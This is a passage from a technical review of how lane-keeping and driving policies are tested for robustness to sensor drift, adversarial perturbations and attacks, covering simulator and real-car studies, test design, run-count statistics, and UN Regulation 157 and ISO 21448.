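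Ordinary reinforcement learning is therefore a strong alternative to adversarial training, as CaRL's resilience after training without an adversary also suggests. The ordinary method failed in every episode of RADAR's tests, but there it had trained without any disturbance and faced a much larger steering error.

### Lane keeping in snow

Aghdasian, Abdollahi and Iglie (2025), in *Tackling Snow-Induced Challenges*, trained policies for steering and throttle in CARLA, with artificial snowflakes, missing lane markings and a slippery road. Their adversary has a fixed share of the controls:

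$$a = 0.9\,a_{\text{policy}} + 0.1\,a_{\text{adversary}} .$$

If the policy steers straight ahead and the adversary outputs full left lock, the wheels turn left by a tenth of their range. The adversary can hold this command indefinitely, so the training can include a lasting steering bias. The policy can cancel the bias by steering a ninth of the range to the right.

The team tested four policies on 50 random routes, with less grip than in training (a friction coefficient of 0.5 instead of 0.6). DDPG is an ordinary reinforcement-learning method, and "AR" marks the policies that trained with the adversary. The last column is the square root of the difference between the squares of the other two figures.

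| Policy | What it adds | Root-mean-square error | Standard deviation | Implied average offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDPG | | 0.42 m | 0.22 m | 0.36 m |
| AR-DDPG | adversary | 0.34 m | 0.17 m | 0.29 m |
| AR-RDPG | adversary and memory | 0.27 m | 0.14 m | 0.23 m |
| AR-CADPG | adversary and direct use of camera images | 0.23 m | 0.11 m | 0.20 m |

Only the first two rows isolate the effect of the adversary, which reduced the error by 19%. Adding memory through the recurrent network reduced it by another 21%, so memory helped at least as much. The study does not report how much results varied between training runs, so some of these differences could be due to chance.

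In all four rows, the average offset is larger than the fluctuation around it. The cars apparently drove to one side of their line for much of a route, an error of the kind that integral action removes. This reading holds only if the figures are distances from the lane centre, as Aghdasian and colleagues describe them. However, their formula subtracts the true lateral position from a predicted one, which would give the error of the position estimate.

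These tests measure performance on a slippery road, not resistance to attack, because they included no adversary. A run ended if the car crashed or changed lanes, but the paper doesn't report how often either happened. It also has no results for a dry road in clear weather, so whether adversarial training worsens normal driving is unknown.

The real vehicle was a JetRacer, a small robot car, on an indoor track made of tatami mats with artificial snow and patches of oil. Aghdasian and colleagues report, without giving numbers, that after further training on real drives, AR-CADPG followed the track more steadily than AR-RDPG and recovered better from disturbances. Both policies had trained with the adversary, so the test shows that such policies can run on a real machine, but not that the adversary helped.

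### OpenPilot's camera network

Adversarial training can also target the network that interprets camera images, without changing the driving policy. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems*, retrained OpenPilot's network on attacked images. That network detects both lane lines and vehicles ahead, but they measured only its estimate of the distance to the vehicle in front, frame by frame in recorded video. The tests involved no steering and did not measure lane departure.

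Auto-PGD was the strongest of the attacks tested. CAP-Attack is the most relevant here because it carries its pattern from one frame to the next and adjusts it as the vehicle ahead moves. The table gives the average distance error in metres before and after training on a mixture of attacks. A positive error means the vehicle ahead seems further away than it is.

| Attack | Training | 0–20 m | 20–40 m | 40–60 m | 60–80 m |
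|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD | original | 34.45 | 8.43 | 8.11 | 8.49 |
| Auto-PGD | adversarial | 5.84 | 2.91 | 3.42 | 1.47 |
| CAP-Attack | original | 29.62 | 6.73 | 6.42 | 6.83 |
| CAP-Attack | adversarial | 4.89 | 2.39 | 2.86 | 0.79 |
| Random noise | original | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.14 |
| Random noise | adversarial | 0.25 | 0.02 | −0.02 | −43.04 |

At close range, adversarial training removed more than 80% of the error caused by both attacks. An error of 5 m is still large when the vehicle ahead is less than 20 m away. The error also keeps the same sign from frame to frame, so a controller can't average it out.

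The last figure in the table is alarming because, with a little random noise, the retrained network would place a vehicle 70 m ahead at about 27 m, and the car might brake for no reason. Chen and colleagues see this as a trade-off for concentrating on close range. The figure could also be a mistake, since the same network was off by less than 1.5 m at that distance under three stronger attacks. The researchers don't report the retrained network's distance errors on clean images, so the noise test is the closest measure of how much retraining worsens performance in normal driving.

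Training on one attack can weaken a network against another. In a test with a stop-sign detector, training on images with a printable pattern lowered its accuracy score under a simple gradient attack from 73% to 41%.

### Preventing collisions at a left turn

Two related studies reward the adversary only for collisions, rather than for minimizing the policy's reward. A driving reward also covers speed, so an adversary that minimizes it may learn to slow the car down instead of making it crash.

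*Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles* (Fan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) presents a method called IGCARL. In the traffic simulator SUMO, a car has at most 30 steps to turn left across oncoming traffic. The policy observes the car's speed and heading and the six nearest vehicles, and controls only the acceleration. At every step, the adversary picks a target acceleration, and a gradient search finds the small change to the observations that brings the policy's output closest to that target. Because the adversary can plan ahead, it may cause a harmless error now if that leads to a crash later.

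The policy trains under two constraints, each with its own Lagrange multiplier. The first requires the policy, when observations are accurate, to choose actions for which the adversary's estimate of future collisions is low. The second keeps the policy's action under false observations close to its action under accurate ones.

CARRL, the method in *Sparse Threats, Focused Defense*, uses the same kind of left turn and again controls only acceleration, but its adversary can attack at most 5 of the 30 steps. Attacked steps are therefore rare in the training data, so CARRL stores them separately and draws half of every training batch from them. It also limits how much an attack can change the policy's behaviour.

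The table shows the percentage of successful turns in each study. DARRL trains against worst-case observations at every step, and SAC-Lag has a safety constraint but no adversary.

| Limit on the false observations | SAC-Lag, attacks at every step | DARRL, every step | IGCARL, every step | SAC-Lag, up to 5 attacks | DARRL, up to 5 | CARRL, up to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 100 | 98.5 | 100 | 96.3 | 81.7 | 100 |
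| 0.01 | 98.5 | 97.4 | 96.0 | | | |
| 0.03 | 16.8 | 57.3 | 74.5 | 68.0 | 48.2 | 96.3 |
| 0.05 | 4.8 | 68.2 | 87.2 | 48.2 | 42.2 | 95.6 |
| 0.07 | | | | 38.7 | 34.8 | 61.3 |

Fan and colleagues report that IGCARL improves the success rate by at least 27.9%. This is a relative increase, from 68.2% to 87.2%, or 19 percentage points. The figure also excludes the smallest perturbations, under which IGCARL did slightly worse than DARRL and two methods without adversarial training.

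IGCARL and DARRL both succeeded more often at a perturbation limit of 0.05 than at 0.03. Raising the limit can't weaken the strongest possible attack, so either Fan and colleagues trained separate policies for each limit or their adversary failed to find the strongest attacks at 0.05. They don't say whether they trained a new adversary against each finished policy.

The two studies also report different results for DARRL. Without an attack, it completed 98.5% of turns in one and 81.7% in the other, although the papers share four authors. At a limit of 0.05, it did worse against an adversary limited to five attacks than against one that could attack at every step, even though the second adversary can do everything the first can. Differences in how the teams trained DARRL may explain this, but comparisons across the two halves of the table are unreliable. Neither study tested IGCARL against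 CARRL.

In normal driving, IGCARL averaged 12.57 m/s, 4% slower than the fastest method. (The paper's figure of 2.5% seems to use IGCARL's speed under attack.) CARRL gave up more speed for safety, averaging 10.98 m/s, 15% slower than an ordinary policy that also completed every turn.

Neither policy steers, so the results provide no evidence about lane departure. One finding that does apply to steering is that a policy can look stable at each step and still fail over a sequence. TD3, an ordinary reinforcement-learning method, barely changed its actions when Fan and colleagues altered single observations, but it completed only about 5% of turns against their planning adversary at the 0.05 limit.

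### Rare attacks, constant attacks and slow drift

*Sparse Threats, Focused Defense* argues that driving is dangerous only at a few critical moments. It also argues that if an adversary interferes at every step, the policy gets too little training in normal driving and learns to counter the adversary rather than to drive well. The paper tests this with a version of CARRL trained against an adversary with no limit on the number of attacks. This version did worse than CARRL both in normal driving and against rare attacks.

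Under attacks at every step, CARRL's success rate was 6.5% lower than that version's, but its collision rate was 26.8% lower. If these are percentage points, the share of runs that ended with neither a collision nor a completed turn must have been about 33 points higher for CARRL. It apparently avoided many crashes by waiting. Waiting is sensible at a junction, but a car on a motorway can't wait for a steering bias to go away.

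Xiong and Chang's more recent tests of planned sensor delays also suggest that timing matters, but their adversary acted in about half of the steps or more, so its attacks were well timed but not rare. Chang also co-authored the IGCARL and CARRL papers, so independent evidence would strengthen the case.

Fan and colleagues argue the opposite, that small errors add up. In one episode they plotted, the rival policies crashed at around steps 15 to 20, after several steps of attack that had seemed to have little effect.

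For slow drift, the limit on the number of attacks matters more than which view describes traffic better. A steering bias of 0.1° that lasts five steps of 0.05 s moves the example car about 5 cm, but if the bias persists, the car settles 0.35 m off centre. An adversary that may act in only five steps can never expose the policy to a persistent bias, while one that acts at every step can if it learns to push steadily.

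Training could reconcile the two views by limiting how often the perturbation may change instead of how many steps it may affect, though none of these studies tried this. Under that limit, misaligned wheels would count as a single event, and the policy would still get long stretches of normal driving between faults.

IGCARL and CARRL also both push the policy to act similarly under true and false observations, a constraint that could backfire in lane keeping. If the false observation places the car 0.3 m to one side of its true position, the policy can satisfy the constraint only by reacting less to position, which means a lower gain. By the resting-error formula, a lower gain does not reduce the offset from a lasting position bias, and halving the gain doubles the offset from a steering bias.

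## Designing and reading a robustness test

None of the driving studies described so far varied both the size and the duration of an error while counting lane departures. A test that does both could follow these steps:

1. Fix the lane margin and the speeds before the first run, so that nobody can redefine failure after seeing the results. For a mid-size car, the margin is 0.85 m on a freeway and 0.48 m on a local road. The speeds should include the highest at which the system will operate.
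2. Choose where the errors enter. For lane keeping, the minimum is the wheel angle, the measured position and the measured heading, each with error sizes in physical units.
3. Vary the size and the correlation time of random errors separately.
4. Add constant biases, slow ramps, and several biases that push the car the same way. Random noise rarely produces these.
5. Freeze each policy and train a new adversary against it.
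6. Run everything in closed loop, long enough for both the error and the controller's response to develop.
7. Drive the same routes without perturbations and report those results alongside the others.

The test should add the wheel-angle error after the steering sensor, so that the sensor still reports the commanded angle, as it might on a car with misaligned wheels.

A full grid of three speeds, three entry points, five sizes and six correlation times has 270 combinations, and 500 one-minute runs of each would take 2,250 hours of simulated driving. To reduce this time, a tester can use a few runs per combination to find roughly where departures begin, then concentrate the remaining runs there.

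### Setting size and duration separately

Many simulators generate drifting noise from the parameters θ and σ, which makes it easy to change two things at once. Lowering θ from 2 to 0.2 per second makes the error last ten times as long, but also more than triples its standard deviation. The following form of the Ornstein-Uhlenbeck process avoids this:

$$e_{k+1} = a\,e_k + s\sqrt{1-a^2}\;\varepsilon_k, \qquad a = e^{-\Delta t/T}.$$

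Here $s$ is the standard deviation and $T$ is the correlation time, and changing one does not affect the other. A very short $T$ gives white noise, while a very long $T$ gives a constant bias that differs from run to run.

The first error in each run should also have standard deviation $s$. If every run starts with zero error, slowly changing errors don't reach this standard deviation in a short test. With a correlation time of 60 s, the standard deviation after 15 s is only 63% of $s$.

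A slow ramp can find the largest tolerable bias in one run. The example car with proportional steering tolerates a constant bias of 0.24°. If the bias grows by 0.01° per second, the car leaves its lane at about 0.25°. At 0.1° per second, the bias reaches 0.35° before the car leaves its lane, because the car takes about a second to respond.

Ramps and sudden biases test different abilities. With integral action, the example car withstands the slow ramp but not a sudden bias of 0.3°.

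Biases in wheel angle, position and heading can have eight combinations of signs. In the earlier example, the car left its lane only in the two combinations where all three biases pushed it the same way. The left and right cases are mirror images for a simple controller on a straight road, but a learned policy may handle them differently, so all eight combinations are worth testing.

Lateral error is a better reward for the adversary than the negative of the policy's reward. Testers can check the adversary's training by comparing its result with that of a constant push at full strength. In the example car, a constant steering error of 0.1° produces an offset of 0.35 m, and the worst possible sequence produces 0.38 m. If a trained adversary with the same limit achieves only 0.2 m, its training has failed, and the low figure is not evidence of robustness. Training several adversaries from different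 random starting points and reporting the worst result reduces the risk of relying on a poorly trained one.

### Matching white noise and drifting noise

A comparison between white noise and drifting noise depends on what the tester holds equal. If both have the same standard deviation, the comparison measures how much harm persistence adds. This is the useful comparison for someone choosing a sensor whose data sheet gives only a standard deviation.

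With equal low-frequency power, both push the car equally hard over long periods. The comparison then tests whether a policy has a particular weakness against persistent errors, beyond the fact that they add up. If white noise has standard deviation $\sigma_w$ and changes every $\Delta t$, its low-frequency power is $\sigma_w^2\,\Delta t$, while that of the drifting noise is $2s^2T$. The two are equal when

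$$\sigma_w = s\sqrt{2T/\Delta t}.$$

The table shows both matches for the example car, with drifting steering noise of 0.1° and 20 updates a second. The distances are standard deviations of the lateral error.

| Correlation time | Drifting noise | White noise, equal spread | White noise, equal low-frequency power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 0.21 m | 0.05 m (noise of 0.10°) | 0.23 m (noise of 0.45°) |
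| 5 s | 0.33 m | 0.05 m (noise of 0.10°) | 0.74 m (noise of 1.41°) |

At a correlation time of half a second, drifting noise looks four times as harmful as white noise when the two are matched one way, and slightly less harmful when they are matched the other way. Both results are correct, so any claim that drifting noise is "worse" has to include how the two were matched.

At a correlation time of five seconds, matching the noises by low-frequency power is no longer fair, because the car responds to a wider range of frequencies than the drifting noise covers, and the white noise fills that whole range. For long correlation times, a tester could match the noises by their effect on a simple reference controller. White noise of 0.63° moves the example car as much as the five-second drifting noise does. A policy that handles this white noise but not the drifting noise has a weakness that the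 reference controller lacks.

*Shift & Drift* used the same σ for both kinds of noise, which matches neither the spread nor the low-frequency power.

### Measures and what they miss

Suppose two policies each drive 100 ten-second runs, and the reward at each step is 1 minus the square of the lateral error in metres. Policy A always drives 0.5 m off centre. Policy B stays within 0.1 m of the centre in 95 runs, but in the other five a bias puts it 1.2 m off centre for the last five seconds.

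| Measure | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward per step | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| Average lateral error | 0.50 m | 0.13 m |
| Largest lateral error | 0.50 m | 1.20 m |
| Runs with a lane departure | 0 | 5 |

Policy B looks much better on both averages, but it leaves a freeway lane in one run out of twenty, while policy A never does. A composite score can hide even more. For example, nuPlan's score does not count lane departures.

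The departure rate is the most direct measure, but it does not distinguish a car that came within a centimetre of the line from one that stayed in the middle of the lane. The largest lateral error shows such near misses. It tends to grow with the number and length of runs, so it is comparable only between tests of equal size.

Time to lane departure indicates whether a driver or a monitoring system could have intervened. Averaging it over failed runs alone can be misleading. By that measure, a policy that fails once in 100 runs, after two seconds, looks worse than one that fails 50 times, after eight seconds each time. A fairer summary is the share of runs still in lane after two, five and ten seconds.

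Steering jitter measures weaving but not drift, since a car can leave its lane while steering smoothly. It is still worth reporting because a policy may limit drift by steering harshly. Some studies define jitter as the change between successive steering commands, others as the rate at which the car moves sideways.

### How many runs

If a policy completes $n$ independent runs without a departure, the highest departure rate $p$ still compatible with this result at 95% confidence satisfies

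$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

If a controller completes 500 test runs without a failure, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is about 0.6%. With one failure in 500 runs, the limit rises to about 0.9%. Demonstrating a rate below 0.1% at the same confidence level takes about 3,000 runs without a failure.

These rates are per run, so they depend on run length. Five hundred ten-second runs add up to only 1.4 hours of driving, so a rate of 0.6% per run means about two departures an hour. Steering noise of 0.1° with a correlation time of half a second takes the example car out of its lane about once every 2.7 hours. At that rate, a test of 500 ten-second runs would contain no departures about 60% of the time.

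Comparing two policies takes more runs. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between departure rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, each policy needs about

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

runs. For 1% and 2%, this gives 7.85 × 0.0295 / 0.0001, or about 2,300 runs per policy. With only 500 runs each, the chance of detecting the difference is about one in four, and there is a 12% chance that the worse policy has no more departures than the better one.

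Two methods can reduce the number of runs needed. One is to give both policies the same routes and noise sequences, and count only the runs in which one fails and the other doesn't. In the best case, where the worse policy also fails whenever the better one does, about 800 runs are enough. The other is to use stronger noise. Distinguishing a 10% failure rate from a 20% one takes only about 200 runs per policy, though the policy that does better under strong noise may not do better under realistic noise.

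All of this assumes that the test runs are independent, so each run needs its own noise sequence, even if both policies share it. A comparison of training methods also depends on how many policies were trained. RADAR's 500 lane-keeping episodes came from five training runs, so they are weaker evidence about the method than episodes from 500 separately trained policies would be.

### Tests without feedback to the steering

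A policy test in a moving car can still be open-loop. In *Real-Time Evaluation of Autonomous Systems under Adversarial Attacks*, Mohan, Xie and colleagues (2026) drove an Audi Q8 through three intersections while three neural networks predicted its path from live data, but the predictions did not control the steering. The networks received 97 numbers describing the car's motion, its place in the lane and nearby road users.

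With accurate data, all three networks had average errors below 0.08 m. When an attack shifted each of the 97 numbers by up to 0.05, the error at the end of the predicted path reached almost 8 m. The attack affected the simplest network most, so the networks differed in robustness despite their similar accuracy in normal driving.

A test like this can identify fragile networks cheaply and safely. It can't measure lane departure, because each prediction starts from the real car's position, so earlier errors don't affect where the car is. Using a single limit of 0.05 for both position and heading is also a poor choice for lane keeping, because it allows a position error of 5 cm but, if the heading is in radians, a heading error of 2.9°. A lasting heading error of that size would put the example car 1.7 m off centre.

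### A real car with 72 perturbations

Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco (2026), in *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, ran closed-loop tests on a Volkswagen Passat fitted with software that altered live camera images or lidar scans before the driving system received them. One of the two systems they tested is a neural network that turns camera images directly into steering commands. The other, Autoware Mini, finds obstacles in lidar data and plans a path around them using a map.

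Of the 72 perturbations, 31 are for lidar and 41 are for cameras according to the description, although 42 camera perturbations appear in the results. The camera perturbations simulate noise, blur, weather, lighting, distortion, colour changes and overlaid patterns. The lidar perturbations simulate weather, missing points, noise, distorted shapes and misalignment.

Each perturbation went through up to three stages:

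- Offline, the researchers applied it to a 128-second recording and measured how much the steering commands or detected obstacles changed.
- On the car's computer, they checked that it ran fast enough, within 33 ms per camera image or 200 ms per lidar scan. Some realistic weather models failed badly, and one snow model took 36 seconds per scan.
- On the road, the car drove itself at 20 km/h along an urban street with parked cars, bends and no lane markings. The researchers began with the strongest setting and reduced it after each failure.

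Failures fell into five classes: steering too erratic to start the drive, too little steering in a bend, too much steering, collision, and leaving a straight section of road because lateral error had accumulated.

Sixteen of the 20 lidar perturbations tested on the road caused a failure at some setting, usually a collision. About four in ten of the camera perturbations did too, and their failures were more varied. Some of the perturbations with the largest offline effects were harmless on the road, while some with small effects caused failures. The table gives the offline effect averaged over all settings and the road outcome at the strongest setting.

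| Perturbation | Offline effect | Outcome on the road |
|---|---|---|
| Camera, raindrops | mean squared steering error of 0.80 | completed the route |
| Camera, high-pass filter | mean squared steering error of 0.10 | collision after 96% of the route |
| Lidar, random thinning | 74% of detections kept | completed the route |
| Lidar, uniform noise | 94% of detections kept | collision after 10% of the route |

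Lambertenghi and colleagues compared offline and road results using rank correlation, which is 1 if two lists have the same order and 0 if they are unrelated. The correlation with the failure rate on the road was 0.56 for offline steering error and 0.40 for lost lidar detections. None of the five camera cases with the largest offline error were among the five that failed most on the road.

Part of this mismatch may be due to chance, because the number of drives suggests that the team tested each perturbation only once at each setting. But mean squared error would predict lane departure poorly even with unlimited data. A steering error of 0.3 rad to the left in every image gives the same mean squared error as a 0.3 rad error that alternates between left and right, although only the steady error pushes the car out of its lane. An offline test could detect the difference by averaging the signed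 error over a second or two.

### Lateral error and drift in the road tests

Only one perturbed drive ended with the car leaving the road through accumulated lateral error. That drive had Gaussian noise on the lidar points at the middle setting. The car collided at the strongest setting and finished the drive at the mildest.

This cause is surprising because such noise presumably changes with every scan. Parked cars probably disappeared briefly from the detections and then returned, and Lambertenghi and colleagues suggest that this flickering can keep the planner from settling on a stable path. Sensor errors that are uncorrelated from one scan to the next can therefore cause a lasting error in the car's path.

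None of the 72 perturbations is described as drifting over time, and each drive used a fixed severity. The closest to a lasting bias is spatial misalignment, which shifts and rotates the lidar points and caused failures at all three settings. The study doesn't state whether the shift stayed the same from scan to scan, so this perturbation may not test a constant calibration error.

The lateral errors in the study are hard to interpret because the main average for each perturbation covers only the drives that succeeded. The car completed the route with Gaussian blur at the strongest setting, but failed at the three strongest settings of a perturbation that blends parts of the image together. Blending still looks milder, with an average error of 0.51 compared with 1.04 for blur, because its average comes from a single drive at the second-weakest setting.

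The road results also lack an unperturbed baseline on the same route. In a later test on a longer route, the camera network's lateral error averaged 1.18 without perturbation, higher than its average under all but two of the perturbations. A lateral error of about 1 is therefore not evidence that a perturbation did harm.

Processing time may have added another perturbation. Applying either of two kinds of noise to the detected obstacles took about 110 ms per scan, during which the car travels 0.6 m. Both caused a collision at every setting, although on average about 94% and 97% of detections survived offline. Removing regions of the scan took just as long and caused no failure, so delay can't be the whole cause. A drive with only the delay would show how much it contributed.

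### Retraining on perturbed data

Lambertenghi and colleagues then retrained the camera network on its original images plus one perturbed copy of each. They compared the retrained and original networks in normal conditions, on wet ground, in sun glare, and with mud or raindrops in front of the camera, using three drives for each condition.

The retrained network completed all 15 drives. The original completed the three in normal conditions but only one of the other 12. That difference is too large to be chance. The retrained network's reliability is less certain, because 15 drives without a failure are consistent with a failure rate as high as 18% at 95% confidence.

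Retraining also reduced the average lateral error in normal conditions, from 1.18 to 1.02. Some of the improvement may come from the additional training. Giving the original network the same extra training on clean images would have shown how much. Both networks were trained and tested on the same street, and none of the test conditions included a steering or position bias, so the result doesn't show that retraining helps against drift.

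An earlier simulator study, *Benchmarking Image Perturbations for Testing Automated Driving Assistance Systems* (Lambertenghi, Leonhard and Stocco, 2025), tested perturbations that are closer to a lasting bias. It collected 38 kinds of image perturbation from the literature and tested 32. For lane keeping, it ran each on ten roads at five strengths in two simulators.

In one simulator, the most damaging perturbation was a shift of the whole image in one direction. The car completed 20% of its runs with the shift, compared with 86% under Gaussian noise. In the other simulator, it completed 64% with the shift and 98% under Gaussian noise. A shifted image resembles the view from a camera that points slightly to one side, so this is some evidence that lane-keeping networks are vulnerable to calibration errors. The 2026 road study did not include this perturbation.

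Retraining also helped in the simulator. In dark, overcast conditions, the reported share of roads completed rose from 5% to 85%, but the 5% is probably a misprint for 50%, because the original network had seven failures there and the other percentages fit a set of 14 roads. In normal conditions the share rose from 64% to 78%, a difference of two roads, while the car's sideways movement more than doubled.

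### UN Regulation 157 and ISO 21448

*UN Regulation No. 157* (United Nations, 2023) sets out how authorities approve automated lane-keeping systems, which steer and control speed without continuous driver input. It covers speeds up to 130 km/h on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and physically separate oncoming traffic. The regulation took effect in January 2021 and has 57 parties, according to a United Nations treaty record (2020).

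An approved system must ensure that the vehicle "does not unintentionally cross any lane marking". The regulation measures from the outer edge of the front tyre to the outer edge of the marking, so the car may drive on the line without crossing it. The system must also aim to return the vehicle to its original safe motion after a disturbance.

Several requirements apply to degraded sensors:

- The system must check itself continuously for failures. If it detects one that prevents it from meeting the regulation, it must immediately ask the driver to take over.
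- The manufacturer must provide evidence that wear and ageing will not reduce the sensors' detection range below the required minimum.
- A single perception error, even without a hardware failure, should not create a hazard.
- The manufacturer must document installation requirements that are critical to performance, such as tolerances on a sensor's angle.

These requirements could cover a drifting sensor, but they specify no size, rate or duration of drift to test. The ageing requirement concerns the sensors' detection range, and a camera can keep its full range while pointing half a degree to one side. The self-check helps only if the system can detect the fault, and it can't detect a lasting position bias without an independent measurement.

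The approval authority must also simulate a fault in at least one unit of the system, and it could choose a slow bias. But the regulation excludes simultaneous failures of several units from this check, so the check would miss the combination of three small biases that takes the example car out of its lane.

The lane-keeping track test includes a lead vehicle that swerves and another vehicle driving close alongside. It lasts at least five minutes for systems limited to 60 km/h and a "sufficient length" for faster ones. Five minutes without a departure is weak evidence on its own, because at 95% confidence it is compatible with one departure every 100 seconds on average. The separate tests on public roads use a vehicle without faults.

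ISO 21448 (International Organization for Standardization [ISO], 2022) covers hazards that arise even when nothing has broken, and lists a lack of robustness to variations in sensor input among their causes. It includes sections on verifying sensing and actuation, and notes that the conditions leading to hazardous behaviour can "gradually happen", which would allow for slow drift. However, the published scope and definitions set no drift test, and the example of a validation target does not specify how long the endurance run should be. ISO has listed the standard for revision since October 2025.

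Which standard covers a bias also depends on its cause. ISO 21448 excludes faults, which ISO 26262 covers, and attacks, which ISO/SAE 21434 covers. A 0.3 m position error could therefore fall under ISO 21448 if the sensor is working within its specification, ISO 26262 if a component has failed, and ISO/SAE 21434 if someone is sending false satellite signals. The car moves 0.3 m off centre in all three cases, so one closed-loop test could provide evidence for all three assessments.
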